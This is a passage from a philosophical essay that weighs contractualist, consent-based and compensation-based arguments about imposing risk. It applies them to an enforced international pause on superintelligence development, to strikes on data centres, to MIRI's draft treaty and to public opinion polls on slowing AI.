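Rüger argues that a worse fault of the ex ante view is that it lets ignorance weaken a victim's complaint. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and every box except Zeta's is reinforced. You must choose between letting him shoot at Zeta, who will die, and letting him shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be permanently disfigured, which reduces their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. A contractualist must save Zeta, because no other hostage stands to lose nearly as much.

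Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Each has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25. Shooting at the weak box is now in every hostage's interest, so the ex ante view favours it. Yet one particular hostage is still certain to die to spare the others a much smaller injury. Contractualists rejected adding up harms because it leads to results like this.

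The same problem affects the selective vaccine. Suppose a computer failure wipes out the records of which 1,000 children have the genetic trait. The vaccine would still kill just as many children, but each child now seems to have only a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so the ex ante view permits it. Frick accepts a similar result, but only where identifying the children who would die is too expensive. Without that limit, a government could strengthen its case for a policy by choosing not to find out whom it would kill.

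Forcing a few people, chosen by lottery, into dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick rules out such a policy with his decomposition test, which requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. Holding the lottery may pass the test, but strapping down an unwilling person afterwards does not.

The ex ante view can also give identified victims too much protection. In another of Frick's cases, Gareth is trapped in a mine. The owners can rescue him or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. Spending it on safety would save two lives on average, but Gareth's complaint about certain death is stronger than any other miner's complaint about an extra two-percentage-point risk. Frick would rescue him. With a million miners, the individual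 complaints would be just as strong, even though rescuing Gareth would then lead to about 20,000 more deaths on average. Frick concedes that contractualism goes too far here and that effects on people's overall well-being must also count.

### Attempts at a middle position

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. A child with a paralysed leg could then object to the injury and to having faced a 100 per cent chance of it. A child killed by the risky vaccine could object to her death and to having faced a 0.1 per cent chance of it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the risky vaccine is the better choice. But Suikkanen accepts that different weights would produce almost any ranking of such cases. His proposal shows that an ex post contractualist can permit vaccination and air travel without contradiction,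 but it gives little guidance to someone who does not already know how to weigh the risk of war against the risk from AI.

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but sets aside ignorance about whose fate is already settled, which is what causes trouble in the Glass Box case. He distinguishes the doomed, whose fate is settled even if nobody knows who they are, from the luckless, who had a real chance of escaping. A doomed person can complain of certain death. The hostage in the weak box is doomed, so her complaint is equally strong whether the glass is opaque or clear.

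A story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, which may not be true, supports the distinction. Pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Planners proposed sending only half of them, with more bombs and too little fuel to return. Before the selection, this would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks people find it repellent because it dooms the selected pilots. A difficulty with his distinction is that whether a vaccine is permissible may depend on whether it kills through random mutations or through a hidden genetic trait, even if the same number of children die. Rüger also doubts that the kind of chance the distinction requires exists.

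On Francis's view, we can add up claims only when they are relevant to each other. A claim's weight depends on its holder's expected loss, so a small risk of death has little weight. A claim's relevance to a stronger claim depends on the worst harm its holder might suffer. Many small risks of death can therefore outweigh one certain death, but no number of headaches can. This allows a government to save 800 people chosen by lottery from a population of eight million instead of one identified man, which the ordinary ex ante view would forbid. The Glass Box objection still applies, because Francis's view permits whatever improves everyone's prospects. The view also implies that sparing enough people a migraine could matter more than saving one randomly chosen person's life.

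### Individual prospects under an enforced pause

An example with invented figures shows how these views apply to an enforced pause. Suppose enforcement would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

| Person | Change in risk from AI | New risk from enforcement | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone far from any target | 4 points lower | 0.5 points, from war | 3.5 points lower |
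| Someone living beside a target site | 4 points lower | 5 points, from war and strikes | 1 point higher |

Enforcement would make the neighbour worse off, so nobody can tell her that it is for her own good. The ex ante view may permit it anyway. She could complain of one point of extra risk under enforcement, while the distant person could complain of 3.5 points if governments did nothing. Her complaint would be stronger only if her new risk rose above 7.5 points. The comparison would be the same if there were only one distant person with these prospects instead of billions.

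This probably understates her complaint. In the vaccine and mine cases, the authorities decide whom to protect from a danger they did not create, whereas a state that bombs a building kills people itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractualists can take this into account, because people may object to the way a principle treats them as well as to its effect on their well-being. Contractualists might accept, for example, that saving others does not justify killing someone. But the distant person can make a similar objection to AI developers, who are also creating a danger.

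A strike that is certain to kill ten identified technicians is much harder to justify. It raises each technician's risk of death from 10 per cent, the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, to 100 per cent. No distant person gains more than 3.5 percentage points, far less than the 90 each technician loses, so the ex ante view rules out the strike however many distant people there are. This changes only if a catastrophe is more than about 50 per cent likely. If the strike would then prevent it completely, a distant person would gain more than a technician lost, since the technician would probably have died anyway. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can therefore accept the ex ante view and still defend such a strike, unless they also accept a separate objection to killing.

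The same strike could look acceptable if the attacker does not know who will die. Suppose the site employs 500 people and ten of them, unknown to the attacker, will be inside when the missiles land. Each employee then has a 2 per cent chance of dying in the strike. Even if the risk of war adds another 0.5 percentage points, each gains 1.5 points overall, so the ex ante view permits an attack that is certain to kill ten of them. Frick could object that the attacker should find out who is on duty if it can do so at reasonable cost. Steuwer has a better answer. If the rota is already fixed, the people on that shift are doomed, and their complaints are about certain death whether or not the attacker knows their names.

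Frick's decomposition test also applies to Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty. People might agree to a system of threatened strikes before anyone knows where the targets will be. But when a government later orders an attack on a particular town, it has to justify that order to the residents based on their prospects at that time, not just their earlier prospects under the treaty.

The ex ante view can also count against the pause. If a pause would lower a fatally ill patient's chance of a cure in time by 20 percentage points but gain her 3.5 points in safety, she would lose about 16.5 points overall. Her complaint would be stronger than any healthy person's complaint against continued development, so a strict ex ante view would forbid the pause. She is in much the same position as Gareth in the mine. To put everyone else's safety first, an ex ante contractualist would need the exception that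 Frick makes for a million miners, which lets the number of people count. Exempting medical AI from the pause, as MIRI proposes, would weaken her complaint if the exempt systems could still find the cure.

### When everyone may die together

In Mass Vaccination, each child's risk is independent of the others', so the authorities can be almost sure that close to 1,000 children will die. The deaths in a catastrophe are correlated, so they happen together or not at all. If enforcement lowers the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, there is a 96 per cent chance that it makes no difference to whether AI kills anyone and a 4 per cent chance that it saves everyone.

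Steuwer uses three imaginary ways of averting a disaster in California to show why this matters. In all three, each of the 40 million residents has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is one.

| Method | What could happen | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball that kills exactly one person | 100 per cent |
| Guns | Each resident has a gun aimed at them, which may fire independently of the others | About 63 per cent |
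| Gas | A gas may turn toxic and kill all 40 million people | 1 in 40 million |

Under the only alternative, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, would lose his leg. In the wheel case, an ex post contractualist can justify sacrificing Bob's leg because doing so prevents a certain death. In the gas case, even the person who fares worst has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If contractualists discount complaints by their improbability, Bob's complaint is now the strongest. If they insist that equal expected deaths deserve equal treatment, they have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, and then it is hard to explain why the football viewers' complaints could not be added up too. Steuwer concludes that the ex post view has to permit the gas.

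Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a different reason for treating equal expected losses differently. In Zameska's example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justifications to actual people and the box may be empty. An attacker choosing between a site with one guard and a site that is probably empty would have a similar reason to choose the second. But the argument seems to give the same answer if the box might contain a hundred people, and Zameska accepts that some readers will see this as an objection to contractualism.

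Supporters of the ex post view disagree about how to treat a death that may never happen, and their answer determines whether the view gives any verdict on a catastrophe. Some count every possible death at full strength. Someone might die if AI goes wrong, and someone might die if enforcement starts a war, so there is a complaint about death on each side. Because this version ignores probability, a 1 in a billion chance of war would produce as strong a complaint as a war that was almost certain. Others, following Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, count a death at full strength only when they know that somebody will be harmed. When harm is less certain, they judge by each individual's prospects, which is the ex ante view.

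The more workable version of the ex post view discounts the complaint of whoever fares worst by the chance that the harm will not occur. When everyone would die together, everyone faces the same risk, so the ex post and ex ante views agree. With the invented figures, doing nothing exposes each person to about four percentage points of risk from AI, while enforcement exposes them to about half a point of risk from war. The complaint against doing nothing is therefore stronger, and on this view enforcement is permissible.

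The two views disagree again once a strike is practically certain to kill someone. Suppose 1,000 people live near the target and each has an independent 4.5 per cent chance of dying in the attack. About 45 of them will die, and there is almost no chance that all will survive. On the ex post view, somebody therefore has a complaint about death at nearly full strength, which easily outweighs a complaint about four percentage points of risk from AI. The ex post view thus forbids this strike but permits a policy with a 1 in 200 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. These priorities are strange, and they arise because the deaths in a war would be correlated. The same reasoning could forbid an AI company to release a chatbot that was practically certain to contribute to one user's death, while permitting it to train a system with a small chance of killing everyone.

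*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. A philanthropist can pay to save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a 1 in a million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. On average the research would save 50 lives, but there is a 99.99995 per cent chance that it would save nobody. Curran argues that anyone who doubts that small claims can add up should treat the patients, on either the ex ante or the ex post view, because the philanthropist could not tell them that other people would probably die if he saved them. Francis disagrees, and would protect eight million New Yorkers from a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying together rather than save a hundred Texans from certain death.

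Much depends on how far a pause would reduce the danger. Curran tests whether a small claim is relevant to a larger one by asking whether its holder would be allowed to refuse the same sacrifice to help someone else. A man who sees a child choking across the road must help her even if crossing carries a tiny risk of death, but few people would say he must accept a 4 per cent risk. If a pause lowers each person's risk by four percentage points, then claims of that size pass Curran's test, and people who add up relevant claims could conclude that billions of them outweigh the lives of ten technicians. If it lowers the risk by only one in a million, the claims fail the test and the technicians' complaints prevail. A contractualist who never adds up claims would protect the technicians in both cases.

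## Can people who were never asked be treated as having consented?

A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed, and boxers may punch each other for the same reason. If everyone endangered by an AI project or an airstrike had agreed to the risk, they would have little to complain about afterwards.

### Why nobody can get everyone's consent

A developer that wanted universal consent to superintelligence would have to ask roughly eight billion people. More than a quarter of them are children, many too young to understand the question, and future generations cannot answer at all. Valid consent also requires people to know roughly what they are agreeing to, but experts disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe. Even if the developer solved these problems, one refusal would stop the project.

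A government that planned to bomb a data centre would face the same obstacles. It could not consult everyone who might die in a resulting war, and trying to would warn the data centre's owners.

If building superintelligence and using force to stop it both required unanimous consent, the rule would favour whoever broke it. Nobody would have the right to build superintelligence, but if a company did so anyway, governments would not be allowed to stop it by any means that endangered bystanders. A voluntary halt would satisfy the rule, because a developer that stops work withholds benefits without putting anyone in new danger. Developers who continue and governments that would use force against them both need a substitute for actual consent.

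### Tacit consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government. A developer could similarly argue that people who use chatbots have accepted the risks of building them, and a government could say that citizens who stay in the country have accepted the dangers of its defence policy.

Silence sometimes amounts to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they understood the question and could have objected without much trouble. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to a risk of extinction in this way. Nobody asked her, and giving up the chatbot would not make her any safer.

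David Hume replied to Locke with the case of a man carried onto a ship while asleep. He can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying on board does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. The objection is even stronger for global risks, since people cannot leave the planet.

### Hypothetical consent

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient because she would probably agree if she could. Perhaps governments and developers can also rely on what people would say if asked.

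Treating people as having consented works best when they stand to gain. An enforced pause might make people safer if they live far from any target, but put those who live beside one in more danger. The first group might well agree, but the second would have good reason to refuse. Likewise, a dying patient might agree to rapid AI development that a healthy person would reject. People who distrust the official estimates of the danger could refuse even if they would gain.

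An advocate of the pause could ask instead what the neighbour would have chosen before she knew where she lived. Few people live beside data centres, so she would probably have accepted the policy. Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind with the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. A buyer cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have sold it on Monday. The neighbour's hypothetical agreement may be evidence that the policy is fair, but she has not actually agreed to it. Unlike the unconscious patient, she is also able to say whether she consents.

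### A duty to agree

In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund describes a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses. Estlund argues that the wrongness of refusing invalidates the refusal, just as a threat can invalidate a "yes", so the passenger is as bound to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. By this reasoning, if people ought to accept a small risk of war to prevent extinction, a government might be justified in disregarding their objections.

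But people can have a right to refuse even when they ought to agree. A woman who refuses out of spite to donate bone marrow that could save her brother's life acts wrongly, but surgeons still may not take it by force. Estlund's example concerns a duty to obey an instruction, and justifying endangering someone's life takes a stronger argument.

Normative consent treats people as having consented to a risk if they had a duty to consent, but it is hard to show that they had this duty without first showing that the risk is justified. A developer who expected AI to cure most diseases could claim that healthy people ought to accept some danger to help the sick, just as a supporter of airstrikes could claim that people near a target ought to accept some danger to protect everyone else. Normative consent doesn't help decide between these claims. It is most plausible for very small risks, like the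 one a man takes by crossing a road to save a choking child.

### Can voters authorise a risk to outsiders?

Democracies regularly impose risks on people who voted against them, for example by raising speed limits or building nuclear power stations. One defence is that the losing side had an equal vote and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. This defence is weaker when a decision could kill everyone or start a nuclear war, because no later vote could undo the harm. A majority also can't authorise some acts at all, such as killing an innocent minority for its own convenience.

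Foreigners have no vote in another country's election. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to build superintelligence, or to bomb a foreign project, would leave about 96 per cent of people unasked.

Voters may also give foreigners' lives little weight. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) describes a survey of 3,000 Americans by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the polling company YouGov. In the survey's scenario, North Korea had tested a long-range missile. Most respondents opposed striking first, but a large minority were in favour. Among many of these supporters, approval did not fall significantly when the scenario involved nuclear weapons expected to kill a million North Korean civilians.

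One remedy is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But the outcome of the decision determines who is affected. If a government decides against a strike, the people near the target may never learn that they were in danger. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore give a say to everyone whom any of the options might affect, which would include almost everybody in almost every decision. Giving everyone a say would be absurd when planning a local bus route, but it is reasonable for decisions about superintelligence or nuclear war, which could affect everyone.

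The principle counts against any company or state that acts on its own authority, whether to build a superintelligence or to bomb one. It is less demanding than unanimous consent, because people can have a say without a veto. But there is no world electorate, so governments, including those that do not hold free elections, would have to speak for their people.

Children need someone to speak for them too. Parents may accept risks on a child's behalf, but normally for the child's own good, and that reason could not justify a strike that made the child less likely to survive. Future people can have only appointed representatives, such as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, and nobody can ask future people whether the representative is right. They have an interest in avoiding both extinction and a ruinous war, so speaking for them does not settle which risk to take.

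### Risk and unchecked power

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the trial. Maheshwari and Nyholm use this case to argue that imposing a risk can be a form of domination.

They draw on Philip Pettit's view that you are unfree if someone else can interfere with your choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, someone who can endanger you whenever they like, without having to answer for it, has power over you whether or not you come to harm. The power is greater if you cannot easily escape it. In another of their examples, cleaners at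 Amazon's offices in 2020 were not told that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms. Cleaners who discovered such a danger could avoid it only by risking their jobs.

This explains why imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm results. It also suggests a remedy that is more achievable than universal consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving the people at risk a part in decisions, a way to challenge those decisions, and institutions that hold the decision-makers to account. Payment alone would leave the decision-makers with the same power over them.

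AI developers currently have much of this unchecked power. A few companies decide which systems to train, and both the American review framework and the September 2026 safety accord are voluntary. A farmer in Kenya has no vote on these decisions and no practical way to challenge them beforehand. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival governments would have similar power over people living near data centres. Those people's safety would depend on the governments' restraint, even in years when nobody attacked.

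Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that it does not naturally explain what is wrong with endangering a baby. They suggest that the wrong may instead be a failure of care. The case for protecting the children Yudkowsky mentions must therefore rest on other grounds.

The account also seems to rule out too much, since someone who throws a frisbee in a park endangers strangers at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against imposing a risk, which other reasons can outweigh. Yet they also write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. If the fun of playing frisbee can outweigh slight domination, the survival of humanity could presumably outweigh much more. Their account is more convincing as an argument for putting checks on those who impose risks than as proof that an unchecked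 strike is always wrong.

A council can criticise a government after an airstrike, but nobody could hold a developer to account after human extinction. Developers therefore need to face scrutiny before they build a dangerous system, as do governments before they launch any strike that might start a nuclear war.

### Testing the draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would subject the use of force to more checks than MAIM would. The main check is review by a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto, which is an improvement on the Security Council. However, these five never have to stand for election, and the draft does not stop a member from voting on its own strike.

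A small group could also decide what counts as a violation. The council can meet with ten members present, and a majority of those voting can extend an emergency change to the training limits beyond its first thirty days. Six governments could therefore keep a limit in force even if it exposed a country to attack.

All the parties meet in a conference that sets general policy and elects the other ten council members. Each party has one vote, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have the same vote as Tuvalu, with about 10,000, if both joined. This protects small states from large ones, but it does not give people an equal say. The draft also does not expressly allow the conference to overturn the council's verdict on a strike.

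States that never joined have no vote or seat, although the treaty's provisions on force apply to them. Article XI lets any party complain that another party has misused force. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. Neither a non-party state whose town had been bombed nor an injured resident of any country could use this procedure. The non-party state would have to find a party willing to complain for it.

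A basic rule of international law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. The drafters of an AI pause treaty can reply that the right to use force comes from self-defence, not from the treaty. But if so, the number of states that have signed does not show that the people of a state that hasn't signed have agreed to anything.

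A non-party could not fairly demand a veto, because its own AI project might endanger everyone else without their consent. It could fairly demand to see the evidence and respond to it before the parties attack, unless even a few days' delay would make the project impossible to stop. This warning might give it time to hide its chips, so the parties could reasonably insist on watching the site in the meantime.

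A state outside the treaty could also ask for a chance to clear itself. Members suspected of a violation can be inspected by a team they helped approve. A non-party that kept to the same limits and passed such an inspection should be as safe from attack as a member. If a state attacked it anyway, a panel on which the attacker had no vote should hear the non-party's complaint. Finally, the non-party could demand that members face the same penalties for the same violations. Otherwise the treaty would let a group of powerful states keep a technology for themselves in the name of safety.

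### What the public has said

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to asking people directly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026. The table paraphrases their questions.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right |
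| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace or go faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
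| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |

Poll results probably depend a good deal on wording. Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart, and both offered the options of stopping and slowing down. Quinnipiac, whose question mentioned safety evaluation, found 77 per cent in favour of one or the other, while CBS found 55 per cent. Support for stopping altogether was 30 per cent in one poll and 12 per cent in the other.

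Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view in the AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. But the poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, also found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of it. Many people who worry about the pace of AI may not want to give politicians more power over it.

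Americans care about staying ahead in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) indicates. More than half of American voters also oppose companies building superintelligence, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). These views are compatible if people want their country to lead in less dangerous kinds of AI, but they would conflict if a pause let a rival catch up.

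Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. The Vesti.az news report *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* describes a Politico poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, 45 to 51 per cent wanted AI to slow down, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted more powerful models for their benefits. In an earlier YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, 60 per cent of Britons favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*.

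These are all wealthy Western countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. This result makes it hard to claim that the world wants a pause, although people can like today's AI without accepting the risks of superintelligence.

### Why support for slowing down is not consent to war

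None of the five American questions mentions sanctions, sabotage or airstrikes. A respondent who wants companies to slow down may have safety tests or new laws in mind. Someone who calls AI development too fast has not agreed to a risk of nuclear war, just as a patient who agrees to take a pill has not agreed to surgery for the same illness. A poll on whether people accept that risk would have to describe the attack, the chance of retaliation and who would probably die, as the North Korea survey did in part.

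Even a large majority in favor of airstrikes would not amount to consent from the minority, or from people in the country under attack, who were not polled. Developers cannot treat the popularity of their chatbots as consent either, because it does not show that the people who like them accept a chance of extinction, and it shows even less about people in other countries.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

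The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has made public approval a condition for building superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

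FLI released a poll with the statement to show that this buy-in was missing. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results from 2,000 American adults, surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" and of the dispute about its benefits and risks. The pollsters classed 64 per cent as "not bought in" because they thought that nobody should ever develop it (30 per cent) or that nobody should do so until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

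FLI's leaders claimed more than these figures show. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. But people can reject that status quo and still want their country to build superintelligence first. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission and that FLI had, although FLI had asked only 2,000 Americans.

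Respondents' top choices for who should decide, for both human-level and superhuman AI, were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing it. This lends some support to the kind of outside scrutiny that Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend, though none of these bodies would represent everyone at risk.

The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, how much would be enough or which countries count. It also requires public approval to lift the ban but not to impose it. This asymmetry is defensible if the ban is enforced by ordinary law, because people who want to create a danger should have to justify it to those they endanger. But enforcing the ban with missiles would also create a danger, which makes the asymmetry much harder to defend. By the statement's own standard, a government should then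 also seek strong public support for using force, including from people who live near the targets.

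## Can compensation make an imposed risk permissible?

A government that cannot get people's consent can still offer them money. If it destroys a foreign data centre with missiles, it may owe something to everyone living nearby, including those who were endangered but not harmed. It owes more to a family whose house burned down. If it has also banned large clusters of AI chips, it may owe something to a university laboratory that had to switch its cluster off. Paying one of these debts does not settle the others. AI developers can likewise owe money to the people they endanger and to those they harm.

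### Debts left by justified acts

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in the mountains by a sudden blizzard. The hiker breaks into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Most people think this is permissible but that he ought to pay the owner afterwards.

The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1910, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*. A steamship had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the waves threw it against the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently. It still made the shipping company pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

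The emergency makes these acts permissible, since even a hiker who couldn't pay for the damage could break into the cabin. But someone with a good reason for causing damage still owes compensation for it. Even if a strike on a data centre were justified, the family whose house burned would have a claim against the attacker. People harmed by a developer trying to cure a disease would likewise have a claim against the developer.

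### Why payment cannot license everything

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks whether compensation can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise violate someone's rights. He counts people as fully compensated if they end up no worse off than they would have been without the act. If a company could fully compensate everyone it harmed, it is not obvious why the law should forbid it from doing anything.

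Nozick gives several reasons why compensation may not be enough. Some injuries are beyond compensation. Even when full compensation is possible, it can be unfair. Suppose you would accept $1,000 for the use of your land, and that use is worth $5,000 to a company. If the company uses the land without asking and pays you $1,000, you are no worse off, but it keeps the whole $4,000 gain. If it had needed your permission, you could have bargained for a share.

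His most original reason concerns fear. Suppose the law let anyone break your arm as long as they paid you $2,000 afterwards, and that this was enough to make up for the injury. Many people who were never attacked would still live in fear of it, and nobody would compensate them. A ban prevents this fear, which payments to the injured cannot do.

Nozick would allow some acts that affect people without their consent. A careful driver may still hit a pedestrian, and he cannot ask permission beforehand because he does not know whom he will hit. Where asking is impossible or very expensive, and the act is useful and does not cause general fear, it may be better to let people go ahead and compensate the victims. Building superintelligence and bombing data centres both fall outside this exception, because either could kill people and would frighten many who never came to harm. Anyone who does either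 therefore needs a justification other than a willingness to compensate the victims.

### Compensation for a ban

Nozick then turns to people who are forbidden to do something that might have harmed nobody. A man with epilepsy could drive all his life without an accident. If other people stop him from driving, they gain some safety, but he loses a great deal in a society that depends on cars. Nozick thinks they should compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. Under his principle of compensation, those who ban an act that only might harm others must compensate the people the ban disadvantages.

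One objection to requiring compensation is that people either have a right to impose the ban, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should not impose it. Nozick replies that they may have the right only if they pay compensation. This requirement also discourages bans that are not worthwhile, because people will not want to pay for a ban if the extra safety is worth less to them than the compensation they would owe.

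The principle does not require compensation for every loss. A manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process is owed nothing if he has other profitable work. Nor is a man owed anything for being forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, explains that Nozick also denies compensation to someone who plans a dangerous act only so that others will pay him to drop it. But Handfield notes that Nozick never developed a theory of disadvantage, so the principle is hard to apply in less obvious cases.

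Large AI companies under a pause would resemble the manufacturer. MIRI's plans would let them keep selling their existing models, so they would lose their most ambitious projects but not their whole business. Under Nozick's principle, their shareholders would probably receive no compensation. Most AI researchers could find other work, but a technician in a town with no other large employer might not. Nozick allows that a person who loses his only means of earning a living may deserve compensation.

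A university laboratory that uses twenty H100 chips to study proteins has a better claim. It is in much the same position as the driver with epilepsy, because the ban would restrict useful work that would probably never hurt anyone. The states enforcing the pause could pay to move the laboratory's chips to a declared facility, or give it computing time there.

Poorer states are a harder case. A country with no AI industry could claim compensation for losing access to the ordinary chips its schools and businesses need. Under Nozick's principle, it has no clear claim for medicines that foreign companies might have invented, since those companies were free not to invent them. Hansson's fair-system condition supports a broader claim. If a poor country has to share the burdens of a pause, it should also share the benefits that remain, perhaps through cheap access to existing models. The Nuclear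 Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain, offering civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

Developers' claim to compensation depends on whether they had a right to build superintelligence. People who share MIRI's fears would compare them to the roulette player and pay them nothing. A government might still pay them to cooperate, but that could encourage others to start dangerous projects in the hope of payment.

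### The libertarian objection

Some critics think Nozick gives up too much. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that people with a right can normally insist on consent, and that money is no substitute for it. Warren cites the legal theorist Randy Barnett's distinction between price and compensation. Paying an agreed price makes an exchange permissible, whereas compensation only tries to restore what an aggressor took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes the related point that payment may make up for a person's loss without undoing the wrong of using them.

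Warren also doubts that anyone can work out a just price without a voluntary bargain. Nozick seems to think a fair offer is enough even if the other person refuses it. The economist Murray Rothbard also worried that nothing limits the use of force once fear of other people's "risky" activities justifies it. MIRI's draft treaty gives some support to this worry, because it would treat any unauthorised training run above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence.

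Warren would rather permit force only against aggressive acts, such as an armed robber breaking into a house, but concedes that this would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a system that might kill everyone is much more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery, so Warren's alternative would be too weak to deal with the greatest dangers. The point about price is harder to answer, because states that ban another country's AI project should not be the only ones to decide what the ban costs it. They could negotiate the sum with that country or let an independent panel set it.

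### Jeb and the falling debris

A permissible risk still raises the question of whether to compensate everyone exposed to it or only those it harms. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Debris from an aircraft falls on him and he loses an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten such injuries.

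Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. One scheme pays this sum to each injured person. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more. Each would cost about $5 million.

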